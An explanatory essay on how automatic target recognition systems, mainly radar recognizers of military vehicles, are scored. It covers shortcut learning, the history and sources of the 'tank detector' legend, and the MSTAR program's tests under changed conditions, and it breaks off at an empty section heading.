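# What decades of automatic target recognition evaluation reveal about shortcut learning

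## What automatic target recognition is and how it is scored

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses software to find objects of military interest in sensor data and identify their type. The objects are mostly vehicles, ships and aircraft, and the data may come from an infrared or television camera, a laser radar or an imaging radar. In a 1993 survey in MIT's Lincoln Laboratory Journal, Dan Dudgeon and Richard Lacoss expected ATR to lighten a pilot's workload and make strikes more precise. Few systems work entirely alone, and *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on ATR, treats most of them as aids to a human operator who stays involved in decisions.

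"Name their type" covers tasks of very different difficulty. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, objected to talk of "the ATR problem" for this reason. When he wrote, it was already feasible to find a known object against uniform ground, but not to find half-hidden vehicles among many other man-made objects. The labels also vary in how specific they are. A system may tell tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, a T-72 tank from an M1A1, or one particular T-72 from another. Writers use "classification", "recognition" and "identification" for these tasks without much consistency, so a bare claim that a system recognizes tanks could mean any of them.

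Most of the public evidence concerns radar images of ground vehicles, because armed forces restrict much of the other data. Even open radar data are scarce. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the data's sensitivity, the cost of collection and the difficulty of labeling. Collection can require paying for flight hours, a test range, foreign military vehicles and drivers. By the paper's count, more than half of radar ATR studies still rely on MSTAR, a US collection of military vehicle images from the 1990s.

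### What a radar image shows

The radar is synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along a flight path into an image of the ground. It supplies its own illumination, so it works at night and through cloud. *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues, 2016) explains how these images differ from photographs in ways that matter for recognition. An object keeps the same size in the image however far away the radar is. Man-made surfaces reflect microwaves very strongly, like mirrors. Resolution can be fine enough to show the flagpole on a putting green, as in a Lincoln Laboratory image of a golf course taken from 7 kilometers away.

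Researchers usually work with chips, small images cut out around one object. In a chip, a tank appears as a cluster of very bright points, where metal faces and corners reflect energy back to the antenna, with a dark shadow on the far side, where the vehicle blocked the beam. Clutter, the return from soil and vegetation, surrounds both. A grainy pattern called speckle covers the whole chip because echoes from neighboring surfaces reinforce or cancel one another. Nothing in the chip marks which pixels belong to the vehicle, and a classifier that learns from whole chips can use any of them.

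The vehicle's own pattern, called its signature, is unstable. Turning the vehicle changes its shape in the image, as it would in a photograph. Speckle adds a difficulty that photographs do not have. According to Dudgeon, changing the beam's angle by a few degrees barely alters the geometry but rearranges the pattern of light and dark spots. El-Darymli and colleagues describe work at the University of California in which the bright points did not stay in place through a single degree of rotation.

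Crews also alter the signature when they turn turrets, open hatches, load trucks, add or remove fuel drums, tow cables and toolboxes, or hang radar-scattering nets over the whole vehicle. Trees can hide part of a vehicle, and nearby objects can reflect radar energy onto it. After such changes, an image of a tank may look more like another vehicle than like earlier images of the same tank. Testers therefore distinguish standard operating conditions, where test images closely resemble the training images, from extended operating conditions, where something has changed.

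### From image to label

In the same 1993 issue of the Lincoln Laboratory Journal, Leslie Novak, Gregory Owirka and Christine Netishen described the usual processing chain, which has three stages: detection, discrimination and classification. Splitting the work saves computation because targets take up very little of the ground a radar image covers. Fast tests run over the whole image, and slower ones run only over the regions that remain.

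Suppose the image shows a howitzer in a field, with some trees and a house nearby. The detector, or prescreener, goes through the image in one-meter cells and looks for cells that stand out from their neighborhood. It flags a cell when

(X − μ) / σ > K

where X is the brightness of the cell, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clutter around it, and K is a threshold that the designer picks. The clutter estimate comes from 80 cells in a surrounding frame, with a gap in between so that the target's own pixels do not leak into it. The howitzer passes. So do a few bright treetops and the roof of the house.

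The discrimination stage discards false alarms, mainly natural ones. Around each flagged spot, the software takes a 120-foot square of ground, now at one-foot resolution, and slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle until it encloses as much energy as possible. It then measures how much the brightness varies, what share of the total power is in the brightest 5% of the pixels, and whether the brightest pixels are scattered or clumped. This stage discards the trees, which tend to produce isolated bright pixels, but probably keeps the roof, which produces lines and patches, as vehicles also can.

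The classifier compares the remaining objects with stored templates of a tank, an armored personnel carrier and a howitzer. Each vehicle needs 72 templates, one for every five degrees of rotation, because it looks different from different angles. The classifier gives each object the label of its best match, unless the match scores below a threshold, in which case it treats the object as clutter. When this works, it rejects the roof and labels the howitzer correctly.

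*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the three-stage design to this Lincoln work and notes that "detection" has since come to include the discrimination stage. Many later studies test only the classifier, on chips that someone has already found, centered and cut out. El-Darymli and colleagues warn that such a classifier can perform very differently when its input comes from the earlier stages.

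### Hits, false alarms and confusions

The probability of detection is the number of targets found divided by the number of targets present. It means little on its own, because software that reported a target at every pixel would score 100%. Testers therefore also measure the false-alarm rate, which counts reports where there is no target. They usually give it per square kilometer, per hour or per image, because nobody can say how many separate opportunities for a false alarm a landscape contains. Lowering the threshold K raises both figures, and a plot of one against the other is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

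Even these simple counts require decisions. In video, one rock can set off 30 false alarms in a second, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* lets the testers decide whether to count that as one error or 30. They must also decide whether detecting a civilian truck of the same model as a military one counts as a hit or a mistake.

Novak and colleagues tested their chain on 5 square kilometers of clutter and 339 target vehicles, 162 of them under radar camouflage. False alarms fell from about 30 per square kilometer after the first stage to 3 after the second and 0.3 after the third. The system kept every uncamouflaged vehicle through all the stages. That perfect score is weak evidence of the system's ability, because the researchers had trained it on those vehicles and set the thresholds so that it would lose none of them.

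Of the camouflaged vehicles, 82% remained after the first stage, 75% after the second, and 70% after the third. The classifier gave the right type to 85% of those that remained, so the chain found and correctly named about six in ten. The final false-alarm rate, 0.3 per square kilometer, was measured over only 5 square kilometers, so it is based on one or two false alarms. When the researchers used one polarization (one orientation of the radar wave) instead of a combination of three, final detection of the camouflaged vehicles fell from 70% to 24% at the same false-alarm rate.

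The standard record for the naming step is the confusion matrix, which compares each object's true type with the type the system reported. Here is an invented example with 100 vehicles of each of three types.

| True type | Reported as tank | Reported as truck | Reported as personnel carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Truck | 3 | 95 | 2 |
| Personnel carrier | 25 | 5 | 70 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and total 255 out of 300, so the accuracy is 85%. That average hides the main weakness, which is that the system labeled a quarter of the personnel carriers as tanks. An operator would want to know how often a given label is correct, which can be found by reading down its column. The system used the label "tank" 118 times and was right 90 times, so an operator can be about 76% confident in a report of a tank, but only if the three types are equally common.

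Accuracy also depends on the mix of vehicles in the test set. With 400 personnel carriers instead of 100, and the same error rates, the same classifier would get 465 of 600 answers right, or 77.5%. The matrix also has no row for bulldozers. This is a forced-choice classifier, which must give every input one of its known labels, so it would label a bulldozer as a tank, a truck or a personnel carrier, and the 85% accuracy would not include that error.

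A score like this describes an experiment. *Definitions and Performance Measures* states that a measured probability predicts future performance only to the extent that future data resemble the test data. The chapter uses the term "external validity" for whether results carry over to operations. One threat it lists is a test that leaves out the dead bugs on the window in front of an infrared sensor.

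### Shortcuts and overfitting

A tester might think of a difference like dead bugs. An unnoticed cue in the collected data that gives away the answer is a harder problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as those in the real world.

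They illustrate this with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers move the shapes around, it does no better than random guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The researchers could not tell which rule the network had learned from pictures made the same way, however many they used.

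Unlike a model that relies on a shortcut, an overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples, so it gets those right but gets new examples from the same source wrong. The usual safeguard is to split the data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This exposes overfitting but not shortcuts, because a random split puts the misleading cue in both parts.

Suppose a team takes radar images of all its tanks in one field and all its trucks in another, then shuffles the image chips and holds some back for testing. A classifier that has learned to tell the two fields apart will pass the test, perhaps with a nearly perfect score. Testing it on more flights over the same two fields would not expose the problem. Geirhos and colleagues report the same problem in medicine. A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans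 from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

Failure under new conditions does not always mean that a classifier relied on a shortcut, and that inference is especially risky in radar. A classifier that relied only on the tank's own bright points would also lose accuracy at a steeper viewing angle, because those points change with the angle. Zhou and colleagues attribute falling accuracy both to models relying on correlations specific to one data set and to targets changing appearance with the imaging geometry. Separating the two causes requires a control, such as changing the ground while keeping the vehicle the same, or deleting the vehicle to see whether accuracy holds up. Geirhos and colleagues recommend checks of the second kind, and cite models that could answer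 questions about a film without being shown it.

### What a test can answer

A random held-out set measures how well a system will do on more images like the ones it learned from. For radar, Liu and colleagues put current accuracy at nearly 99% on MSTAR's standard setting. If the data contain a shortcut, that figure is still a correct estimate of performance on similar images, because they will contain the same cue.

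Measuring performance under changed conditions requires a test in which evaluators deliberately change something, and the result applies only to that change. Good accuracy at a new depression angle (the angle at which the radar points down at the target) does not show how accurate the system will be on different soil or when the tank has fuel drums on its back. Liu and colleagues still consider such changes a significant challenge.

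A system should decline to name a type when an object is outside its library, the set of types it has been given. Dudgeon expected most real situations to include such objects and described confusion matrices with an extra "unknown" column for them. A system can fill that column only if it can reject an input, as the Lincoln classifier did by requiring a minimum matching score. That classifier rejected 86% of the clutter objects that reached it and labeled the other 14% as armored personnel carriers.

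## The 1960s tank detector and the story told about it

The best-known story about a shortcut concerns tanks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told it in a 1992 essay, *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. In the early days of neural networks, the army decided to train one to recognize tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks behind the trees, and trained the network to tell the two sets apart. It also correctly sorted pictures they had held back from training. To make sure, they took more pictures in the same wood, but the network failed completely on the new ones. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures without tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one. The network had learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them.

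The tank story is an excellent illustration of why held-back pictures do not expose a shortcut. The Dreyfuses concluded more broadly that a network will generalize as people do only if it resembles the human brain in its structure and even its upbringing.

They also called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus published nearly the same passage in a book that year without that word, as if the story were history, as the programmer Jeff Kaufman pointed out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Neither version cites a source.

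### Versions that disagree

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the essayist Gwern, collects retellings found during a search for the story's source. They agree on very little. The Dreyfuses put the tanks in sunshine, but a popular 1998 version by Neil Fraser puts them under cloud. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that someone had developed two rolls of film differently and that the researchers found out within hours. In Blay Whitby's version, the photographer shot the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, and the network distinguished the photos by the angle of the shadows.

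In other versions the network has to separate American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. The story is set in the days of the first neural networks, in the 1980s, or during the 1991 Gulf War. In some versions the Pentagon discovers the error in its own tests, while in others officers see it at a demonstration, or robot tanks start shooting at everything on hazy days. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

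Some versions of the story change the kind of failure. In these, the network fails on its first test with pictures from outside the training set, which overfitting could explain without any difference in weather between the photos.

Kaufman doubted the story for three reasons: the early tellers themselves called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, it flatters the audience at the expense of experts, and nobody who worked on such a project had come forward to correct it. He had also assumed that the work could only have happened five to ten years before 1992. In 2017 a reader sent him a 1964 paper about finding tanks in aerial photographs, and he withdrew that assumption. The contradictions between versions show that the tellers had no common record to work from, but not whether the first telling was based on something real.

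### What Philco-Ford built

Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, engineers at the electronics company Philco-Ford, wrote the 1964 paper. Kanal recalled the project in a 1991 foreword that Gwern reprints. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had been promoting the perceptron, an early neural network. He first proposed it to the US Office of Naval Research in 1957, as James Dobson recounts in *Early Machine Learning and Artificial Animal Intelligences*. Nobody yet had a dependable way to train a perceptron with several layers. Kanal's group kept the layers but calculated the weights statistically.

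Their building block was the threshold unit. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

where θ is a fixed threshold. Units in the first layer each look at a small patch of the image, and the patches overlap. Later units take the first layer's yes-or-no answers as inputs and decide whether the whole area holds a target.

Kanal, Randall and their colleague T. J. Harley worked through an example of this design in a 1968 paper, which Ashok Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). At a resolution of one foot, a target area of 12 by 25 feet contains 300 picture elements. A single threshold unit covering the whole area needs 300 weights. A more powerful rule that also uses products of pairs of elements needs about 45,000, too many to estimate from a handful of photographs of enemy vehicles. So they divided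 the area into 27 overlapping blocks of 5 by 6 elements. Each block's unit has only 30 weights, and the same sample tanks can be used for every block. A second set of samples is then used to set the 27 weights of the final unit. They estimated that fitting the whole design is about as hard as fitting one unit with 57 inputs.

Harley and colleagues saw no point in the repeated corrections by which a perceptron learned. With a fixed set of samples, they argued, many of those procedures end up close to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical statistical rule that takes one calculation:

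w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of the target samples, m₀ is the average of the others, and S describes how the inputs vary together within each group. The formula gives no protection against a misleading cue. If every tank photograph were brighter than every empty one, the difference in brightness would be part of m₁ − m₀ and would affect the weights. Whether the Philco-Ford system could have learned the weather therefore depends on how the engineers processed the photographs before training.

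They applied a Laplacian, an operation that compares each point with its neighbors. A common form multiplies a point's brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of its four neighbors. If a point has brightness 50 and its neighbors are all 40, the result is 200 − 160 = 40. Brightening the whole picture by 30 raises the point to 80 and its neighbors to 70, but the result is still 320 − 280 = 40. Flat areas give zero, and edges stand out. In a 1962 project report that Gwern quotes, the group wrote that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale", along with gradual changes across the picture.

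According to Kanal, the method worked well enough on tanks that the Army agency paying for the previously unclassified project classified its final reports. The money promised for the next stage went instead to a group working on optical filtering. Kanal is the only witness to the Army's reasons, and he had a stake in the project and was writing almost three decades later. An agency can also classify a report because of its photographs rather than its results.

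His group did have demanding standards for testing. A reconnaissance frame in the 1968 paper has a million positions to check, in 60 orientations, for 100 kinds of target, which makes six billion chances of a false alarm. The engineers wanted no more than one false alarm in a hundred frames. To be 95% confident of that, a tester would have to run about 300 empty frames without a false alarm. The engineers concluded that published recognition rates of 90, 95 or even 99.9% usually showed that a technique did not suit the problem.

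By that standard, the network's success in the legend was not very impressive. In Fraser's version, it correctly classifies all 50 held-back pictures without tanks. Even if the weather had played no part, a perfect score on 50 pictures is compatible with a false alarm rate of about one in 17.

### Fredkin's question

In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that the story came from him. At a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, he had heard someone present a "random net" that could be trained to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, Fredkin said that the two pictures showed the same field, but the one with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

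Fredkin suggested this from the audience and did not say that anyone had checked it. Gwern reasons that if anyone had proved Fredkin right, Fredkin would have heard about it and mentioned it.

The speaker may have been one of the Philco-Ford engineers. Kanal and Randall presented "Target Detection in Aerial Photography" on August 26, 1964 at WESCON, a convention for electronics engineers. The July 1964 issue of *GRID*, a bulletin for engineers in California, lists Los Angeles as the location of that year's convention. The city and approximate date fit, but the phrase "random net" fits less well because the Philco-Ford weights came from statistical estimates. The phrase better describes a perceptron, which several groups were working with.

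Even if this was the talk, Fredkin could have been right that one picture was brighter than the other but wrong that the network used brightness as a cue. A Laplacian would have removed a uniform difference in brightness before the first threshold unit received any input.

### Did the failure happen?

Gwern concludes that the story is "definitely not real as usually told" and suggests how it could have developed. In this reconstruction, Kanal and Randall present their work, Fredkin asks his question, and nobody in the room can answer it. Listeners repeat the objection because it is a good one, and in time they describe the possible flaw as an actual one. Each teller also supplies an account of how people found the flaw, which the story would otherwise lack. Dreyfus then publishes one version, and later writers copy it.

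This is plausible, though most of the steps are guesses. The 1964 paper and Kanal's foreword are firmer evidence. The number of images in the paper matches some versions of the story, but neither document mentions a failure, a field trial or a second round of photographs. The pictures appear to have been taken from low altitude under similar lighting. The software applied a Laplacian to each picture, then reduced it to black and white.

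The missing field trial counts against the claim that somebody discovered the network had learned the weather, because without new photographs there was no occasion to discover it. The network could still have learned the weather without anybody noticing. If it relied on a shortcut and nobody tested it on pictures from another day, it would have left the same records as a network that worked.

The main evidence against the second claim is the Laplacian, which removes only some cues. It preserves edges, including the edges of shadows, so it would not have stopped the network in the Dreyfuses' version from learning shadows. Strong sunlight also increases contrast. If every value in the earlier example doubled, to 100 and 80, the result would double from 40 to 80. Depending on where the engineers set the cutoff between black and white, a sunny picture could therefore have kept more marks than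 a dull one. Gwern found the engineers' description of this step hard to follow. Tire tracks or a different stretch of ground could also have remained visible. The evidence makes the simplest version, a network that measured average brightness, very unlikely for this system, but it does not rule out other shortcuts.

It also covers only one system. Gwern argues that if the Army had sponsored other neural networks for tanks, their reports would have surfaced by now, and at least one has. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) is a contractor's report, released from CIA files in 2005 with the contractor's name blacked out. The contractor planned to use a learning machine called CONFLEX I, but the machine's memory failed, so the team simulated it on two small computers. They trained the simulation on aerial pictures of aircraft, bridges, road intersections, tanks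 and plain background, and tested it on distinguishing tanks from background.

The contractor complained of having few examples of each class and mostly civilian objects, conditions in which accidental cues can easily enter the data. Nothing in the report resembles the legend, but the report's existence weakens the argument that the legend had no other possible source.

At the Stanford Research Institute, Duda and Munson (1967) also looked at ways to simplify aerial photographs for a pattern-recognition machine, in *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*. Jack O'Connor used declassified CIA documents to piece together the history of an early secret program to recognize features in satellite images, and published it only in 2022, as *Undercover Algorithm*. Because such work can stay secret for so long, half a century without a published account is weak evidence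 that a project never existed.

Secrecy also explains why the rumor could last. Someone could have answered Fredkin's question by showing the trained system tanks under cloud and empty fields in sunshine. A network that relied on brightness rather than on the tanks themselves would have got nearly all of those wrong. Even without that experiment, the test photographs and their dates would have answered much of the question.

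Once the Army classified the final reports, outsiders could not read them and the engineers could not publish them. Critics could not prove the charge, and Kanal, who said in 1991 that the method had worked, could not show the results. His group could still write about general design, and did so in 1968, but that paper gives no detection rate for the Army project. The engineers' silence was to be expected whether the system had succeeded or failed.

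### Is the danger exaggerated?

Gwern's second argument, which matters more for modern systems, is that the tank story would give a misleading idea of how often neural networks fail this way even if it were true. Gwern was writing mainly about the networks of 2017, and thought a network that detected only brightness was possible but much less likely than in the 1960s.

Programmers now routinely standardize the brightness of images before training. They also use augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture, such as shifted, cropped, recolored or darkened ones, to teach the network to ignore those changes. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images at the time, apply small filters across the picture, so they tend to respond to edges and shapes.

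The larger claim is that varied training data discourages shortcuts. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has over a million pictures in a thousand classes, taken by many people in many places. A shortcut that works for one class is unlikely to work for hundreds of others, so training on such data should favor features of the objects themselves. Someone with only a few hundred tank pictures would normally start from a network already trained on ImageNet and adjust it. If the network still learned a shortcut, a heat map showing which parts of the picture affect its answer should reveal it. Gwern cites a demonstration in which covering the sky in a picture of a tank did not disrupt a network's recognition of the tank, while covering the treads did.

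The evidence Gwern gathers is more mixed than the conclusion. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a car classifier on ImageNet and tested it on the cars in another collection. Its score fell from 57% to 36%. Because the score did not fall to nearly zero, Gwern reasonably concludes that the classifier, which was not a neural network, had learned something real about cars. But it lost more than a third of its score on the same kind of object, which would be serious in a system that picks targets.

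In Thomas Dietterich's insect project, student workers photographed preserved specimens of 54 classes in alcohol, one box at a time, with a single class in each box. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heat map showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. Gwern can fairly count this as a success for heat maps, but it also repeats the tank story in a real laboratory run by an expert who knew the story. Darkening and cropping the pictures would probably not have helped, because augmentation removes only the cues someone thought to vary. Dietterich advised randomizing the order of photography even without knowing what that controls for.

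Gwern does not deny such cases, but argues that developers catch most of them before deployment, and worries more about systems that competently pursue a badly chosen goal. How the two dangers compare is partly a matter of judgment, but researchers can test the claim about variety. As training data become more varied and networks become larger and better pretrained, a recognizer should lose less accuracy when the same object appears against a new background. Its accuracy should also fall toward chance when researchers delete the object and leave only the background. If large networks trained with augmentation still identify the missing object well above chance, those remedies have not been enough for that kind of data.

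Radar images of vehicles are a hard case for the prediction because there are few classes and a collection team often has to image one vehicle at a time in one place, much as Dietterich's students did. Researchers have since deleted the vehicles from such images and measured how often a classifier can still identify each missing vehicle from the surrounding ground.

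## The MSTAR program, 1995 to 1999: testing away from the training conditions

The images in those experiments came from MSTAR, a US program of the 1990s whose evaluators wanted to know how recognizers perform when conditions differ from those in training. Earlier evaluators had seldom tested this. In a 1986 survey, *Automatic Target Recognition*, Bir Bhanu wrote that the evaluation of algorithms was still "in its infancy". Developers reported good classification on very small data sets, but in practice their systems succeeded only partly and raised many false alarms. One comparison of methods for outlining targets used only 51 infrared images.

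Developers normally divided their labeled images so that the training and test sets represented similar scenarios. Bhanu wanted both sets to resemble the real world as well, but thought it impossible to collect images of every condition a system might encounter. Developers had to settle for 10 to 200 typical images for each class, viewing angle and scenario. If a collection was unrepresentative, the test set was unrepresentative in the same way, so developers could not detect the problem from the score.

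*Multidimensional Automatic Target Recognition System Evaluation*, by Kolodzy at Lincoln Laboratory, described an "electronic terrain board", a graphics workstation that combined very detailed laser-radar, infrared and visible-light data with models of sensors and targets. Testers could modify a measured image and see how a recognizer's output changed.

The same laboratory came closer to testing under new conditions with its three-stage radar system. In *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993) built templates from bare vehicles and tested them on camouflaged ones. Among the camouflaged vehicles that reached the classifier, it correctly identified 96% of the personnel carriers and 89% of the tanks but only 71% of the howitzers. It rejected another 16% of the howitzers as clutter. The test covered only camouflage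 at a depression angle of 22.5 degrees, so it does not show how a turned turret or a steeper view would have affected the results.

### Predicting a signature instead of storing it

Covering those other changes would have required many more templates. Twelve turret positions alone would have raised the Lincoln system's 72 templates per vehicle to 864, and different depression angles or open hatches would have added more. Novak and colleagues expected that covering every combination of viewing angles would take too many templates for a computer to handle.

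MSTAR, short for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition, was an attempt to avoid storing them. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, funded the program, and the Air Force's Wright Laboratory managed it. *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1995) says the program aimed to reliably recognize large numbers of target types, including vehicles whose parts had moved, that carried different equipment or that were partly hidden from the radar.

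The program chose model-based recognition, in which software calculates how a vehicle should appear in a radar image. Keydel, Lee and Moore argued in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (1996) that designers could adjust such a model to a new situation without retraining the system. A recognizer that depends on measured examples is limited to the situations in its reference data.

Suppose the radar looks down at 17 degrees and the software has picked out a bright object. The search module starts with a hypothesis, perhaps a T-72 tank at a 40-degree angle with its turret forward. The prediction module uses a model of the tank to calculate the features this hypothesis implies, such as the positions of the brightest points, the texture, the overall dimensions and the outline of the shadow. The extraction module measures the same features in the real image, and the matching module scores how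 well the two sets agree. The search module can then change the hypothesis by turning the turret 30 degrees or trying a different vehicle, and repeat the comparison.

The 1995 report sorted everything that affects an image into three groups. Class factors are what the system is meant to determine, such as the type of vehicle and the direction it faces. Known factors, such as the depression angle, are available from the aircraft. Noise factors, such as dents, are unknown and of no interest. Ross and colleagues wanted features that were discriminating, meaning sensitive to class factors, and robust, meaning insensitive to noise factors. They also wanted features to change predictably with the known factors.

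By these definitions, the soil under a tank is a noise factor, and a feature that responds to soil is a bad feature, even if it reliably separates vehicles that stood on different ground.

A prediction calculated from a tank's shape has the advantage of containing no trace of the field where the tank was parked, but it can be wrong. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that real radar data do not exactly match the assumed models, and they had argued at length about whether to attribute disagreements to prediction or to feature extraction. Every disagreement is a prediction error if a feature is defined as whatever the extraction software outputs, but the software can be wrong too if the feature is defined by the real vehicle. They recommended defining features by the real vehicle wherever that made sense, though it often did not for bright points and texture.

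Methods based on stored examples remained competitive. Novak, Owirka and colleagues reported in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* that a newer Lincoln system, still based on templates, recognized targets significantly better than systems using conventional radar images.

### What each extended condition does to the image

MSTAR's planners chose its extended operating conditions, or EOCs, to reflect real battlefields. Keydel and colleagues listed depression angle, squint angle, articulation, configuration, obscuration and variation within a target class, each of which affects the image differently.

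A change in depression angle alters the shadow. On level ground, a part of the vehicle at height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(θ), where θ is the depression angle. The angle also affects where high parts appear. Radar sorts echoes by distance, and the top of a turret is closer to the aircraft than the ground directly beneath it, so it appears too near the aircraft by about h × tan(θ). Radar engineers call this displacement layover. For a part two meters above the ground, the formulas give these values:

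| Depression angle | Shadow length | Layover |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 17° | 6.5 m | 0.6 m |
| 30° | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |

Going from 17 to 15 degrees moves the high part by about a quarter of the MSTAR radar's one-foot resolution, while going from 17 to 45 degrees moves it by four or five times the resolution and removes more than two thirds of the shadow. The bright points also change in strength, because a metal plate that reflects the beam straight back at one angle may reflect it elsewhere at another.

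Squint is the angle by which the radar looks forward or backward instead of straight out to the side of the aircraft. When the radar looks straight out, the layover and the shadow lie along the same line in opposite directions. With squint, the shadow still points away from the antenna, but the tall parts of the vehicle lean toward the flight path, so the vehicle appears skewed.

Articulation means that a part of the target has moved. For the public MSTAR images, crews turned turrets, raised guns, opened hatches and moved a radar dish. When a turret turns, the bright points from the turret and gun move while the hull's stay in place, and the shadow changes too. Two surfaces that formed a corner, and so sent a strong echo back to the radar, may no longer form one.

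Configuration refers to equipment that crews can add or remove. The public images include T-72s with fuel barrels and others with reactive armor (explosive blocks fixed to the outside). These additions produce their own echoes and can block echoes from the surfaces behind them.

Variation within a class includes differences between versions of a vehicle and between individual vehicles of the same version. A recognizer trained on one T-72 may have learned that tank's particular fittings. Obscuration includes blocking of the beam by a tree or an earth bank, and layover from a tall object nearby. At a depression angle of 30 degrees, the top of a ten-meter tree appears almost six meters closer to the radar than its base, and may overlap the image of a tank parked in front of it.

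Nearly all these conditions concern the vehicle, the viewing geometry or an object blocking the view, and none changes the ground under the vehicle.

### How far is the test from the training?

The evaluators needed a way to describe how far a test departed from training. In *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997) proposed four terms for performance: accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility. They wanted results that were meaningful to managers comparing technologies, users considering an application and developers choosing an approach. Testers using the terms had to consider how the test data related to the training data and to the conditions the system could model.

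With an ordinary classifier, a tester only has to compare the test data with the training data. With a model-based system, the tester must also consider which conditions the model can predict. Suppose a system was tuned on T-72s with the turret forward, using a model that can turn the turret but cannot represent camouflage nets. Good results with the turret forward show that the system handles familiar conditions. Failure with the turret turned means that the model does not work as designed. Failure under a net means that the model lacks something and needs to be extended. A single recognition rate averaged over all three tests would hide these differences. Extensibility, in the ordinary sense of the word, would be success with the turned turret, where the model has to make up for missing training images.

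The same paper defined a second group of concepts for the resources needed to build and run a system: efficiency, scalability and synthetic trainability. The last became important later, when researchers tried to train recognizers on simulated images.

Ross and Mossing (1999) reported in *MSTAR evaluation methodology* that, after three years of regular evaluations, the program had a more mature understanding of independence in testing. Test images lack independence if they nearly duplicate the training images, and a contractor lacks it when grading its own software. The 1995 plan had provided for both self-evaluation and government evaluation. Ross and colleagues expected the government team to make spot checks, fill gaps, settle conflicting results and run the tests that most needed an outsider.

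### Train at 17 degrees, test at 15

MSTAR's radar, built by Sandia National Laboratories, collected images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 1996. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, lists the contents of the public release as 17,096 chips of 23 individual objects of 11 types, plus 100 larger scenes without targets. The types include tanks, personnel carriers, a truck, a bulldozer and Slicy, a machined test object made of simple shapes.

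In 1998 Timothy Ross and colleagues published *Standard SAR ATR evaluation experiments using the MSTAR public release data set* so that researchers could compare their results. In the basic experiment, researchers train a classifier on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. For the T-72 with serial number 132, for example, the release has 232 images at 17 degrees and 196 at 15.

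The training and test images are separate, and the change of angle is enough to rearrange the speckle, so a classifier that had only memorized its training images would do badly. But for a given serial number, the 15-degree test images show the same vehicle, with the same equipment, at the same site. The protocol is a reasonable first test but an easy one, because the classifier only has to recognize that vehicle from a slightly different angle.

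In another 1998 paper, *An evaluation of SAR ATR algorithm performance sensitivity to MSTAR extended operating conditions*, John Mossing and Ross tested harder cases, using extended conditions both singly and in combination. They remarked that tests near the training conditions give near-perfect results. A near-perfect score on the basic experiment therefore cannot show which of two recognizers would perform better at 30 degrees or with different equipment on the tank. Isolating a condition can show why performance fell, provided that nothing else changed.

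In the public data, more than one condition often changes at once. The inventory lists ordinary and articulated versions of three vehicles at 30 and 45 degrees, but the articulated ones were in a different scene. A researcher who trains on the ordinary images and tests on the articulated ones therefore changes both the turret or hatch and the surroundings, and either could cause a drop in accuracy.

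The tests of variants have a similar problem. Of the 23 objects, 11 are T-72s. Three of these (serial numbers 132, 812 and S7) come from the Alabama collection and the other eight from Florida, so training on one group and testing on the other changes the site as well as the tank. Testers can avoid this by staying within one collection, but they then have fewer variants.

Only the T-72 and the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle with three examples, have more than one vehicle in the public MSTAR data. Every image of the ZSU-23/4 antiaircraft gun, for example, shows the same gun, so no split of those images can test whether a classifier has learned the type or just that particular vehicle. The public data also has no category for partly hidden vehicles, so researchers who use these images to study obscuration have to simulate it.

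### Sequestered test sets

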